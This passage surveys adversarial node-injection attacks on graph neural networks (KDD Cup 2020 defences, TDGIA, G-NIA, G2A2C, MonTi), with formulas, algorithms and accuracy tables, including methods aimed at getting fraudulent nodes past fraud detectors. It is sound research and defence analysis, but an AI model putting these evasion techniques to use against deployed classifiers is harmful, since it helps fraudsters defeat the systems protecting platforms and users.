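A *filter* removes nodes that look injected before the model makes its predictions. Typical filters removed nodes with a feature above 0.4 in absolute value or with more than 90 links. To pass the feature filter, an attacker has to give up four-fifths of the allowed feature range. In a model that averages neighbours, the attacker then needs about five times as many injected nodes for the same effect on a target. The degree filter restricts the attacker much less, because 90 edges per node instead of 100 still allows 45,000 edges in total.

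Some real papers also have features above 0.4, so a filter that treated all nodes alike would delete them too. But the defenders had the test papers, without their labels, so they could exempt every known paper from the filter.

*Feature normalisation* rescales the inputs so that extreme values count for less. For example, Zheng and colleagues later used this formula on the same graph:

$$x' = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

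where $\mu$ is the mean of the features and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. A value one standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.5, and a value ten standard deviations above it becomes 0.94. The extreme value has less than twice the effect of the ordinary one, where it would otherwise have had ten times the effect.

With *neighbour sampling*, the model uses a random selection of each node's neighbours. If a target has three real neighbours and one injected one, and the model draws two, half of the draws leave out the injected node. In the other half, the injected node makes up half of the sample. Sampling therefore makes the attack less predictable but does not lower the injected node's average weight.

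Several leading teams also used *layer normalisation*, which shifts and rescales each node's vector separately:

$$h' = \frac{h - \operatorname{mean}(h)}{\operatorname{std}(h)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the entries of $h$, the vector of a single node. Normalisation makes the vectors (0.2, −0.1, 0.1, −0.2) and (2, −1, 1, −2) identical, so an attacker gains nothing from making every feature ten times as large. It works best when the model normalises the input before combining neighbours, because otherwise a very large injected vector can dominate the sum. Zheng and colleagues apply normalisation to the input and after every layer except the last. It protects against large values but not against a vector of normal size that points towards the wrong class.

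The teams used different underlying networks. SPEIT used TAGCN, a variant of the GCN whose layers can each combine information from neighbours several links away, while NTT Docomo Labs used GIN, which weights a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours. Zou and colleagues suggest that drawing on a wider neighbourhood makes some models more robust to small local changes. But Zheng and colleagues found that two undefended models of this kind, SGCN and APPNP, seemed sensitive to attack, so a wider neighbourhood may help less than the defences added to the model.

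### Strong against a plain GCN, weak against the defences

Zou and colleagues report that most of the top attacks cut the accuracy of an undefended GCN from 68.37% to below 35%. The same attacks had very little effect on the 12 best defences, whose weighted average accuracy was 68.57% on the clean graph. The most damaging submission, from a team named u1234, lowered that average by 3.70 percentage points, and no other submission lowered it by more than 2.30.

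The best defences were also about as accurate as the plain GCN when there was no attack, so a defence could be robust without losing accuracy. Some of the others may have lost accuracy, since the plain average of the 12 was only 65.54%.

Nineteen of the 28 attacks had almost the same effect, lowering the average of the three best defences from 70.02% to between 69.33% and 69.49%. The most likely reason is that these defences removed or neutralised most of the injected nodes, so it hardly mattered how a team had optimised them.

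These results give reason to distrust the large accuracy drops on undefended models that most earlier papers reported. An attack can sharply reduce the accuracy of a plain GCN but fail against a rule that deletes nodes with too many links.

However, the defenders had advantages that a real platform would lack. They knew that an attack was coming and how large it could be. A filter at 90 links makes sense when the rules cap injected nodes at 100, but an attacker without that cap could spread the same edges over more nodes. The attackers also had to submit without knowing the filters. TDGIA, which Zou and colleagues designed in 2021 with access to the defences, did more than twice the damage of the best submission.

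### Did the competition turn research towards continuous features?

*Intruding with Words*, by Lei and colleagues, dates the shift towards continuous embeddings from KDD Cup 2020 and cites TDGIA, HAO and the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues as examples.

The overlap in people is good evidence that the Cup directly influenced two of these. Xu Zou and Xinyu Guan, whom THUDM credits with the dataset, later wrote TDGIA with Qinkai Zheng of the SPEIT team and Jie Tang, a co-chair of KDD Cup 2020. Zheng, Zou and Tang also worked on the benchmark, which kept the Cup's types of limits on nodes, edges and feature values. Two software libraries include Cup entries as baselines, with SPEIT's attack in GRB and the one from ADVERSARIES in PyPI's *GraphWar*.

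Graph injection predates the Cup, although Zheng and colleagues credit the Cup with introducing it. Wang, Cheng and colleagues injected fake nodes in 2018, and Sun and colleagues did so in 2019. The Cup added a shared test on a large graph, against unknown models that were not retrained.

Continuous features would probably have spread without the competition. Reddit, a dataset from 2017, already had them, and so did ogbn-arxiv, which came out in 2020 independently of it. Cora also changed for reasons unrelated to attacks. Zheng and colleagues took their version of Cora from a 2019 paper on graph networks, which had removed duplicate papers and replaced the binary features with word embeddings because the original data leaked information. Once the standard datasets had continuous features, attacks on such features were likely to follow.

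The change was also only partial. *Cluster Attack* (2021) still used the discrete versions of Cora and Citeseer alongside Reddit and ogbn-arxiv, and G-NIA (2021) also covered both discrete and continuous features.

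## TDGIA: optimising continuous features after choosing the weak points of the graph

Most teams in KDD Cup 2020 spread their edges evenly and relied on the features to degrade the model's predictions. The topological defective graph injection attack (TDGIA), which Zou and colleagues presented at the KDD conference a year later, instead links the injected nodes to the targets that a new neighbour would influence most, and then optimises the features. The "defects" are existing nodes with so few links that one more has a large effect.

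The setting is the competition's, a black-box evasion attack.

### Scoring the targets

A layer of a graph neural network typically gives each node $v$ a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors, $f_v = \sum_u w_{uv} h_u$, where $h_u$ is the vector of neighbour $u$ and $w_{uv}$ its weight. Linking injected nodes to $v$ changes this sum by

$$\Delta f_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \Delta w_{uv}\, h_u \;+\; \sum_{u \in I(v)} w_{uv}\, x_u$$

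where $N(v)$ is the set of real neighbours, $I(v)$ the set of injected ones and $x_u$ an injected node's features. The real neighbours lose some weight, and the injected features enter.

The attacker has not chosen the features yet, so the size of the change is still unknown. But the weights depend only on the edges, and the attacker can look for targets where an injected node would get a large one. In a GCN the weight is $1/\sqrt{\deg(u)\deg(v)}$, and the injected node's degree is $d$ if it uses its whole degree budget. In models that take a plain mean, such as some versions of GraphSAGE, the weight is $1/\deg(v)$. Since the attacker doesn't know which kind of model the victim is, TDGIA adds the two:

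$$\lambda_v = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\, d}} + \frac{k_2}{\deg(v)}$$

With $k_1 = k_2 = 1$ and $d = 100$, the scores are:

| Degree of target | GCN term | Plain-mean term | $\lambda_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The formula is simpler than it looks. Both terms fall as the target's degree rises, so for any positive $k_1$ and $k_2$ the score just ranks the targets from the fewest links to the most. The constants start to matter when TDGIA brings in the surrogate model's confidence:

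$$\mu_v = (\alpha p_v + 1 - \alpha)\,\lambda_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the target's presumed label, which is the surrogate's prediction on the clean graph. Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.33, so the factor in brackets ranges from 0.67 to 1, and confidence can raise a score by at most about half.

The likely purpose is to avoid wasting edges on targets that earlier injected nodes have already flipped. With the values that Zou and colleagues used, $k_1 = 0.9$ and $k_2 = 0.1$, and with $d = 100$, a target with two links has $\lambda_v = 0.114$ and one with three links has $\lambda_v = 0.085$. If the surrogate gives both the same $p_v$, the target with two links ranks first. If that target has already flipped and its $p_v$ has fallen to 0.05, its final score is 0.078. The target with three links then ranks first, because its $p_v$ of 0.9 gives it a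 score of 0.082.

The same factor also makes TDGIA rank a target with $p_v = 0.9$ above one of the same degree with $p_v = 0.5$, although the second is probably easier to flip.

The GRB library's version of TDGIA swaps the two published constants, putting 0.9 on the plain-mean term and 0.1 on the GCN term. With those weights, the target with two links in the example would stay ahead even after it had flipped. Both versions still put the least connected targets first, so the swap probably has little effect on the results.

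### Does the rule hold in deeper networks?

The derivation above covers a single layer. For networks with several layers, Zou and colleagues prove by induction that the change in a node's output still depends on the changes in the weights. The proof assumes that each change is much smaller than 1, an assumption that is weakest for the targets TDGIA prefers. For example, in a model that takes a plain mean, if a target has only one real neighbour, that neighbour has a weight of 1, and one injected node cuts it to 0.5.

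However, TDGIA uses the score only to rank targets, so a rough formula may be good enough. Later tests support the ranking. Zheng and colleagues used TDGIA to attack ten models, most of which had defences, and average accuracy fell by 6.7 points on the papers with the fewest links, 1.9 points on the middle group and 0.5 points on the papers with the most links. Ngo and colleagues reported in 2026 that modification attacks are also less effective against well-connected nodes.

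### A loss that lets go of lost targets

Once the edges are in place, the attacker needs a loss to minimise. The obvious choice is $\ln p_v$, the negative of the cross-entropy. Its slope with respect to $p_v$ is $1/p_v$, which is 2 at a probability of 0.5 and 1,000 at a probability of 0.001. As $p_v$ approaches 0, the slope grows without limit. Zou and colleagues call this gradient explosion and warn that it makes the optimisation unstable. They replace the loss with

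$$L_v = \max(r + \ln p_v,\, 0)^2$$

and average it over all targets. Its slope is

$$\frac{\partial L_v}{\partial p_v} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2(r + \ln p_v)}{p_v} & \text{if } p_v > e^{-r} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To find the steepest point, differentiate the upper expression again, which gives $2(1 - r - \ln p_v)/p_v^2$. This is zero at $p_v = e^{1-r}$, where $r + \ln p_v$ equals 1. For any $r$ of at least 1, the slope therefore never exceeds

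$$\frac{2}{e^{1-r}} = 2e^{r-1}$$

Zou and colleagues use $r = 4$, so the slope peaks at about 40.2 when the probability is 0.050 and is zero when the probability is below 0.018. Because the expression is squared, the slope shrinks smoothly to zero between these points. Without the square, the slope would rise to 54.6 and then drop abruptly to zero.

But the attacker does not set $p_v$ directly. The injected features change the network's raw score for each class, and the softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Call the raw score of the presumed label $z$. The slope of $p_v$ with respect to $z$ is $p_v(1 - p_v)$, so the slope of $\ln p_v$ with respect to $z$ is just $1 - p_v$, which is never more than 1. The table compares the two losses for $r = 4$:

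| $p_v$ | $\ln p_v$, slope in $p_v$ | Smooth loss, slope in $p_v$ | $\ln p_v$, slope in $z$ | Smooth loss, slope in $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 8.7 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 13.2 | 0.50 | 3.31 |
| 0.27 | 3.7 | 19.9 | 0.73 | 3.93 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 40.2 | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 8.8 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

So the explosion mostly cancels out before the gradient reaches the features, unless the software computes the probability first and rounds it to zero. A more serious fault is that the slope of $\ln p_v$ in $z$ is largest for targets that the model already gets wrong, which Geisler and colleagues also found with cross-entropy when they attacked edges. The slope of the smooth loss is largest near a probability of 0.27 and vanishes for badly misclassified targets, so the targets whose classification is still in doubt determine which way the features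 move.

The cut-off comes well after the prediction flips. The competition's graph has 18 classes, so a paper whose presumed class has a probability of 0.05 is certainly misclassified, yet it still contributes to the gradient. This probably helps in a transfer attack, because the victim model may still correctly classify a target that the surrogate only narrowly misclassifies.

### Keeping features in range with a sine

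Injected features have to stay between a minimum and a maximum. A *clamp* enforces this by replacing any value outside the range with the nearest limit, but the gradient is then zero for any feature outside the range. For example, if the maximum is 1 and a feature has reached 1.3, a small change to the feature leaves the clamped value at 1, so the gradient can't guide further changes to it.

TDGIA instead computes each feature from an unrestricted number $s$:

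$$x = \frac{\max + \min}{2} + \frac{\max - \min}{2}\,\sin(s)$$

For a range of −1 to 1, this is $\sin(s)$. If a step takes $s$ from 1.4 to 1.9, the feature rises from 0.985 to its maximum of 1, then falls to 0.946. The gradient is zero only exactly at the limits, so the optimiser can still move the feature in either direction.

Projected gradient descent avoids the same problem because it resets the stored value, which the next step can lower. The sine therefore helps only when the clamp is inside the function that the attacker differentiates. Zou and colleagues' published algorithm uses both the clamp and the sine, while in the GRB version the user must choose one. Choosing the clamp there also switches the loss back to $\ln p_v$.

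### Adding the nodes in batches

The full attack runs as follows:

1. Train a surrogate model and record its predictions for the targets, to stand in for the true labels.
2. Compute $\mu_v$ for every target on the current graph.
3. Add a batch of injected nodes, and link them to the targets with the highest scores, as many as the degree budget allows.
4. Start the new features from random noise, and optimise them on the surrogate for 2,000 steps.
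5. Return to step 2 until the node budget runs out.

Each batch is 20% of the node budget, or 100 nodes on the competition's graph. With 88 edges each, these nodes reach 8,800 of the 50,000 targets. AFGSM adds one node at a time, which Zou and colleagues found too slow for adding hundreds of nodes to a large graph.

After each batch, the targets it reached have one more link and often a lower $p_v$, so they rank lower. The five batches together have 44,000 edges, fewer than one per target, but TDGIA distributes them unevenly. A target with very few links can receive an edge in several batches, while a well-connected target may receive none.

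The GRB code also assigns the chosen targets to injected nodes. It sorts the targets by predicted class and gives each injected node a mix of classes, in proportion to the number of targets in each class. Each injected node's feature vector must therefore mislead the model about papers on many subjects, whereas AFGSM designs its injected nodes for a single target.

Let $T$ be the time one pass through the surrogate takes, which grows with the number of edges times the number of features. Scoring the targets takes about one pass per batch, so optimising the features takes nearly all the time. With $B$ batches of $S$ steps, the total is on the order of $SBT$. Zou and colleagues write that this is usually less than the time needed to train the surrogate, but in their own settings the two are about equal, since five batches of 2,000 steps match the 10,000 epochs of training. Unlike NIPA, the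 attack is practical on the competition's graph.

### Results against the competition's defences

Zou and colleagues ran TDGIA against the 12 best defences from KDD Cup 2020. Their surrogate was a GCN with three hidden layers and layer normalisation. FGSM here means random edges with features optimised on $\ln p_v$, and u1234 is the team with the most damaging competition entry. Accuracies are in per cent:

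| Attack | Plain average | Top three | Weighted average | Weighted loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.54 | 70.02 | 68.57 | |
| SPEIT | 61.89 | 68.16 | 66.13 | 2.44 |
| FGSM | 59.80 | 67.44 | 65.04 | 3.53 |
| u1234 | 61.18 | 67.95 | 64.87 | 3.70 |
| AFGSM | 59.22 | 67.37 | 64.74 | 3.83 |
| TDGIA | 55.00 | 64.49 | 60.49 | 8.08 |

TDGIA did more than twice the damage of any other method and led on all three scores. In the plain average, the defences lost 10.5 points, which means they misclassified about 5,300 more papers. That is 10 to 11 extra mistakes for each injected node, which had links to at most 88 targets.

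Part of TDGIA's advantage over the competition entries comes from hindsight, since Zou and colleagues chose the cap of 88 edges to get past the defences' degree filters. They applied the same cap to FGSM, AFGSM and SPEIT, so the comparison with those three is fairer. It also shows how much the cap may have helped. FGSM, with random edges and nothing new in its features, beat every competition entry except the one from u1234. SPEIT's method lowered the defences' scores by 2.44 points in this test, while the team's competition entry had lowered them by 1.25.

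The filters on feature size are harder to reconcile with the results, because TDGIA's features could reach 1, well above the 0.4 cut-off that THUDM gives as an example. TDGIA probably did most of its damage against defences without such a filter.

### Reddit and ogbn-arxiv

On two other graphs, Zou and colleagues tested seven standard models also used as defences in the competition, including a GCN with layer normalisation and RobustGCN, a variant meant to resist attacks. The attack could again inject up to 500 nodes, with up to 100 edges each.

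| | Reddit | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|
| Target nodes | 55,334 | 48,603 |
| Range of injected features | −0.25 to 0.25 | −1 to 1 |
| Weighted accuracy without attack, % | 95.62 | 71.34 |
| Loss under SPEIT, in points | 1.63 | 2.71 |
| Loss under FGSM | 1.82 | 2.72 |
| Loss under AFGSM | 2.01 | 4.38 |
| Loss under TDGIA | 7.48 | 12.81 |

The average Reddit post has about 100 links and the average paper in ogbn-arxiv about 14, so the degree rule predicts a smaller loss on Reddit. It also predicts the largest loss on the competition's graph, whose papers have fewer than nine links on average. But the loss there was smaller than on ogbn-arxiv, most likely because the teams that built the defences expected an attack and filtered their inputs.

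The tests on Reddit and ogbn-arxiv are also easier for the attacker because one of the seven victims is nearly the same model as the surrogate. The code that Zou and colleagues released trains every model twice, builds the attack on one copy and tests it on the other.

Larger budgets did much more damage. With 2,000 injected nodes, about 4% of the number of targets, the accuracy of several models, including GraphSAGE and SGCN, fell below 10%.

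### Edges did more than the loss

To separate the effects of TDGIA's two steps, Zou and colleagues combined its smooth optimisation with other ways of placing edges on the competition's graph. Choosing edges by score nearly doubled the loss of accuracy compared with placing them randomly or evenly. For example, FGSM with the smooth optimisation lowered the defences' accuracy by 4.14 points, while TDGIA lowered it by 8.08.

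The smooth optimisation added much less. It raised the damage of FGSM from 3.53 to 4.14 points and that of AFGSM from 3.83 to 4.09. The loss and the sine appear to have been switched on together in these comparisons, so the results do not show which one helped. The figures include no measure of variation between runs, which matters more for a gain of 0.3 points than for one of 4 points.

This doesn't mean that features matter little. All of these variants optimise continuous features by gradient, and the ablation only compares two ways of doing so. A test in *JANUS* gives a better idea of what the features can do alone. Each attack had one node and one edge per target, which leaves TDGIA's edge score almost nothing to decide. The victim was an undefended two-layer GCN, and the misclassification rates in per cent were:

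| Attack | Cora (binary) | Citeseer (binary) | Pubmed (continuous) | OGB-Products (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 25.1 | 21.9 | 23.2 |
| AFGSM | 26.1 | 39.9 | 66.0 | 75.2 |
| TDGIA | 31.2 | 44.2 | 70.9 | 95.3 |
| *JANUS* | 60.7 | 66.9 | 89.5 | 98.6 |

TDGIA's features were highly effective on the two datasets with continuous features and much less effective on the two with binary features. By 2025, a newer attack had outperformed TDGIA on all four.

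The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of loss. Against the 12 competition defences, TDGIA cost the following numbers of points with each surrogate:

| Surrogate | Weighted loss, in points |
|---|---|
| GCN | 8.08 |
| APPNP | 6.81 |
| GIN | 6.42 |
| RobustGCN | 6.04 |
| SGCN | 5.69 |
| TAGCN | 5.67 |
| GraphSAGE | 4.87 |

Even with its worst surrogate, TDGIA beat every other attack in the test. Zou and colleagues suggest that attacks built on the GCN transfer best because most of the other models are variants of it. This is plausible, but another possible reason is that several of the leading competition teams had defended with the same model as the surrogate, a GCN with layer normalisation.

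### Defenders who know what is coming

The 12 competition defences predate TDGIA, so the tests don't show how it would perform against defences adapted to it. For example, a defender who lowered the filter from 90 edges to 80 would catch every injected node that used the full 88. The attacker could then limit each node to 79 edges, but would lose about a tenth of the edges.

Zheng and colleagues come closer to showing what a prepared defender can do. They used *adversarial training*, in which the model trains on attacked graphs, and found that it also worked when they injected adversarial nodes during training. On the competition's graph, TDGIA cut the accuracy of an ordinary graph attention network from 68.0% to 56.6%, with large variation between runs. With adversarial training, the same kind of network's accuracy fell only from 67.9% to 67.7%.

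TDGIA was still the strongest of the five attacks in that benchmark, lowering weighted accuracy by 2.37 points, about twice as much as SPEIT. This figure is not directly comparable to the 8.08 points from the earlier test, because the benchmark gives the best model about 65% of the weight.

The budget also suited TDGIA, because five hundred nodes with 88 or 100 edges each can reach nearly every target. Few real papers in these graphs have so many links. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) limited each injected node to the graph's average degree, about four on the continuous version of Cora. With 5% injected nodes, TDGIA lowered the average score of three undefended models to 87.4%, while the paper's own attack lowered it to 76.5%. The scores start close to 100%, so they probably count only nodes that the models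 classified correctly before the attack. TDGIA barely lowered the scores of models that delete links between dissimilar nodes.

Another weakness is that TDGIA chooses edges before features. Lan and Yuan object that methods that settle features and edges in separate stages may coordinate them poorly. They are referring to methods that choose features first, but the objection also applies to TDGIA. It fixes a set of targets without checking whether any allowed feature vector can make the model misclassify all of them, and it never moves an edge afterwards. Injecting nodes in batches helps only partly, because a later batch can reinforce an earlier one but cannot undo its choices.

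## G-NIA, G2A2C and MonTi: networks trained to generate the injected nodes

TDGIA optimises its injected features from random noise in every attack and reuses nothing from earlier attacks. The alternative is to train a *generator*, a neural network that takes a target and its surroundings as input and outputs an injected node's features and edges in a single pass.

Let $L_t(x, e)$ be the attack loss on target $t$ when the injected node has features $x$ and edges $e$. An attacker who starts afresh solves the problem on the left for every target. An attacker with a generator $g_\phi$ solves the one on the right once:

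$$\min_{x,\,e}\; L_t(x, e) \qquad\qquad \min_{\phi} \sum_{t \in T_{\text{train}}} L_t\bigl(g_\phi(t)\bigr)$$

After training, attacking a new target only requires computing $g_\phi(t)$. The weights $\phi$ are fitted to the training targets $T_{\text{train}}$, so the approach depends on new targets being similar to those. Training also takes time, so the approach saves time overall only if the attacker has many targets.

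### OPTI: how much damage one node can do

*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (CIKM 2021) introduced two methods that attack an already trained model by adding a single node to its graph. OPTI optimises each attack separately, and G-NIA is a generator meant to match OPTI's results in far less time.

OPTI treats the node's features and edges as free variables and lowers the loss

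$$L_t = Z_{t,y} - \max_{k \neq y} Z_{t,k}$$

where $Z_{t,k}$ is the surrogate's probability that the target belongs to class $k$, and $y$ is the correct class. The loss is negative once the model misclassifies the target.

OPTI attacked every node of three graphs in turn, using one injected node and one edge each time. The GCN misclassified 100% of 10,004 Reddit posts, 98.6% of 10,494 Amazon products and 95.0% of 2,110 Citeseer papers. The attacker had full access to the victim model in these tests, which is the most favourable condition for an attack.

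### Choosing whole edges by gradient

Both methods have to choose whole edges, although gradients describe only small changes. They use a technique called *Gumbel-Top-k*. Each possible neighbour $i$ has a score $z_i$, and a softmax turns the scores into fractional edges:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp\bigl((z_i + \epsilon g_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl((z_j + \epsilon g_j)/\tau\bigr)}, \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

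Here $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $g_i$ is the resulting *Gumbel noise*, $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the noise, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how close the result comes to a single whole edge. Without noise, three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0.5 get these fractions:

| Temperature | First candidate | Second candidate | Third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
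| 1 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a low temperature the outcome is almost a discrete choice, but it still has a gradient with respect to the scores. The noise makes the attack try other candidates, and it fades as training goes on. With $\epsilon = 1$, the third candidate has the highest noisy score 14% of the time, the same as its share at a temperature of 1.

To choose $k$ edges, the method repeats the softmax $k$ times and masks the candidates it has already picked. The edges stay slightly fractional during training, but the method rounds them to 0 or 1 in the attack.

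G-NIA uses the same technique to select words. On Citeseer, it scores all 3,703 words and selects as many as an average paper has. Only the last step differs for continuous features, where a sigmoid function maps each output to a value between 0 and 1, which G-NIA then scales to the range of the real features.

### G-NIA: features first, then edges

G-NIA generates an injected node in two steps:

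1. A two-layer network produces the features. Its inputs are the surrogate's internal state for the target and two columns of the surrogate's weights, one for the correct class and one for the most likely wrong class.
2. A second two-layer network scores the target and each of its direct neighbours as possible endpoints for an edge. It receives the same inputs, along with the candidate's state and the features from step 1.

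AFGSM chooses which words to use by subtracting one of the same two columns of weights from the other. G-NIA learns how to combine the columns and can adapt the result to each target.

On Reddit, G-NIA made the GCN misclassify 99.9% of the targets. When the edge network no longer received the injected node's features, the rate fell to 62%. Choosing the edge at random roughly halved the attack's performance, and copying the features from a random real node weakened it even more.

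These comparisons leave out the simplest rule, always linking to the target. For a post with the average 3.7 links, a random choice among the target and its neighbours picks the target only about one time in five. That rule might have worked as well as the learned choice.

The table gives misclassification rates in per cent for one node and one edge, on test targets that G-NIA had not seen in training:

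| Attack on a GCN | Reddit (continuous) | Amazon products (continuous) | Citeseer (binary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| AFGSM | 68.6 | 85.8 | 84.6 |
| G-NIA | 99.9 | 98.8 | 85.6 |
| OPTI | 100 | 98.6 | 87.0 |

G-NIA came within 1.5 points of OPTI on every graph and slightly beat it on the product network, so OPTI is only an approximate upper bound.

Running times are available only for Reddit. Attacking all the test posts took OPTI 2,333 seconds and G-NIA 5 seconds, but G-NIA's time excludes training.

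In a harder test, one injected node had to fool three nearby targets at once. G-NIA reached 92.6% on Reddit, 95.4% on Amazon products and 63.5% on Citeseer. AFGSM nearly matched it on Citeseer, with 63.2%, but reached only 51.9% on Reddit.

G-NIA also transferred better to other models on graphs with continuous features than on Citeseer, whose features are discrete. When the attacker trained it on a GCN and attacked two other models, the misclassification rates on the continuous graphs were between 94.6% and 99.9%. On Citeseer they were 36.5% and 28.9%, compared with 21.1% and 19.9% without an attack. An attacker who can set every feature to any value in a wide range can probably make the attack strong enough to work on an unfamiliar model too. However, anomaly detectors later found nearly all of G-NIA's nodes.

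### G2A2C: learning from the victim's answers

Instead of training a surrogate, an attacker can alter the graph, query the victim model and learn from its prediction. In February 2022, Ju and colleagues used this idea in GA2C, a reinforcement-learning attack limited to binary features. By November it had become G2A2C, short for gradient-free graph advantage actor-critic, and *Let Graph be the Go Board* extended it to continuous features. The attack is "gradient-free" because it needs no gradients from the victim or a surrogate, though the attacker's own networks still learn by gradient descent.

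An attack on one target proceeds as follows:

1. A *node generator* reads the graph up to two links from the target and outputs features for an injected node.
2. An *edge sampler* gives every possible neighbour a probability and draws one.
3. The attacker queries the victim on the altered graph and computes a reward.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the node has used its edges, and the next node starts at step 1. The attack stops early if the target's label flips.

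The reward for an edge is the increase in the victim's loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the class that the victim predicted before the attack. The attacker therefore needs the victim's probabilities but not the true labels. There is a bonus if the predicted label flips. Generating features brings no reward until an edge connects the injected node.

Suppose the first edge lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.8, and the second lowers it to 0.4. The rewards are 0.12 and 0.69. NIPA's rule counts only new errors, so it would have given the first edge a negative reward. Ju and colleagues tested an accuracy-based reward in their own method. With three injected nodes per target on Cora, the GCN's accuracy was 71.3% with that reward and 57.1% with the loss-based one.

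The *actor-critic* method has two parts. The node generator and edge sampler are the actor, which takes the actions. The critic is a third network that predicts the total reward still to come. For an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the actor minimises

$$-\ln p(a_t \mid s_t)\,\bigl(R_t - V(s_t)\bigr), \qquad R_t = \sum_{j \ge t} 0.95^{\,j-t}\, r_j$$

where $p(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the actor gave to the action, $R_t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction. In the example, $R_t$ for the first edge is 0.12 + 0.95 × 0.69, or about 0.78 without any bonus. If the critic had predicted 0.5, the edge did better than expected, and training makes it more likely. If the critic had predicted 1, training would make it less likely.

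This design allows G2A2C to learn features. NIPA's Q-learning estimates a value for every possible choice, and Ju and colleagues point out that there are more than $10^{41}$ ways to pick 20 words out of 1,000, so NIPA used a fixed procedure to set features instead. G2A2C's generator outputs a probability for each word, draws a sample and rounds it to 0 or 1. In training, it passes the gradient back as if the rounding had not happened, which is called the *straight-through estimator*. For continuous features, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation and draws from that normal distribution. A penalty keeps the number of words, or the distribution of values, close to that of real nodes.

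With one node and one edge per target, the misclassification rates of a GCN in per cent were:

| Graph | No attack | TDGIA | G-NIA | G2A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (binary) | 18.4 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 36.3 |
| Citeseer (binary) | 21.1 | 44.2 | 36.5 | 49.4 |
| Amazon Computers (binary) | 24.4 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Amazon Photo (binary) | 17.8 | 32.5 | 25.2 | 33.6 |
| Pubmed (continuous) | 21.9 | 67.2 | 68.3 | 74.1 |
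| Wiki-CS (continuous) | 21.3 | 84.2 | 81.1 | 86.6 |
| OGB-Products (continuous) | 24.3 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 97.4 |
| Reddit (continuous) | 8.5 | 91.8 | 94.6 | 98.7 |

G2A2C led on all eight graphs, by 1.1 to 6.8 points over the best rival.

If G2A2C leads because it avoids a surrogate, its lead should grow when the other methods' surrogate differs from the victim. In further tests on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, three other models replaced the GCN as the victim, while the other methods kept their GCN surrogate. G2A2C's average lead over G-NIA rose from 10.2 to 13.1 points, but its lead over TDGIA fell from 6.3 to 5.3. Learning from queries clearly works, but these results only weakly support the claim that relying on surrogates weakened the other methods.

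### What a query costs

G2A2C also has information in this comparison that the other methods lack. TDGIA and G-NIA never query the victim when they work from a surrogate, while G2A2C needs the victim's probabilities for the altered graph after every new edge. One training pass over 1,000 targets with one edge each takes at least 1,000 queries. The published tests don't limit the number of queries or report it. On a real platform, the attacker might have to create an account for every query, which would attract attention long before the final attack.

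Ju and colleagues also leave to future work the development of a reinforcement-learning attack that generalises, so it is uncertain how far a trained G2A2C can be reused on new targets. Such reuse was the main attraction of G-NIA.

Other query-based attacks search separately for each set of targets. *Cluster Attack* groups the targets by how they respond to perturbation, assigns an injected node to each group and then searches for features. On Cora and Citeseer, its success rate was lower with fewer queries.

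The 2025 attack by Liu and colleagues copies the target's features and changes a fixed number of entries. Each changed entry is set to whichever end of the allowed range is farther from its current value, so with a range of 0 to 1, 0.2 becomes 1 and 0.7 becomes 0. The attacker queries the victim, keeps a new set of changes only if the loss improves, and records which entries have helped so that it can try them more often. The attacker chooses which entries to change instead of searching over continuous values, and needs neither a surrogate nor a trained generator.

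### MonTi: all the nodes at once

G-NIA and G2A2C were built to attack with one node or one target at a time. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (AAAI 2025), Choi, Kim and Whang consider a gang that wants a fraud detector to classify all its fraudulent nodes as harmless. Their method, MonTi, generates the features and edges of all the injected nodes together.

An attacker who adds nodes one at a time must choose how many edges the first node gets before designing the later ones. Most methods therefore give every node the same number of edges. This can waste edges, because in a GCN an injected node's influence on each target shrinks as its degree grows.

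For example, an attacker might inject two nodes with ten edges in total to attack ten targets, each of which has two real links and so has degree 3 after the attack. Nine targets flip when the injected nodes have a combined weight of at least 0.15 in their sum, and the tenth needs 0.3. If each injected node has five edges, its weight at each target is 0.20. The attacker then has to link both nodes to the harder target, and the remaining eight edges reach only eight of the other nine. If one node instead has a single edge, its weight is 0.35, which is enough to flip the harder target alone. The other node can use nine edges to reach the nine easier targets with a weight of 0.16 at each, so all ten flip.

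MonTi divides the edges in this way:

1. It gathers the gang's target nodes and up to 128 nodes within two links of them, chosen by a learned score.
2. A *transformer*, a network in which every input can influence every other, processes these nodes together with the injected ones, which start as random vectors.
3. From the results, MonTi computes the features of all the injected nodes and a score for every possible edge from an injected node, including edges to other injected nodes.
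4. Each injected node gets one edge to a target. The remaining edges go to the highest scores overall, with no limit per node.

Like G-NIA, MonTi trains on a surrogate and uses Gumbel-Top-k for discrete choices. Its loss is zero for any target the surrogate already classifies as harmless, so training concentrates on the others.

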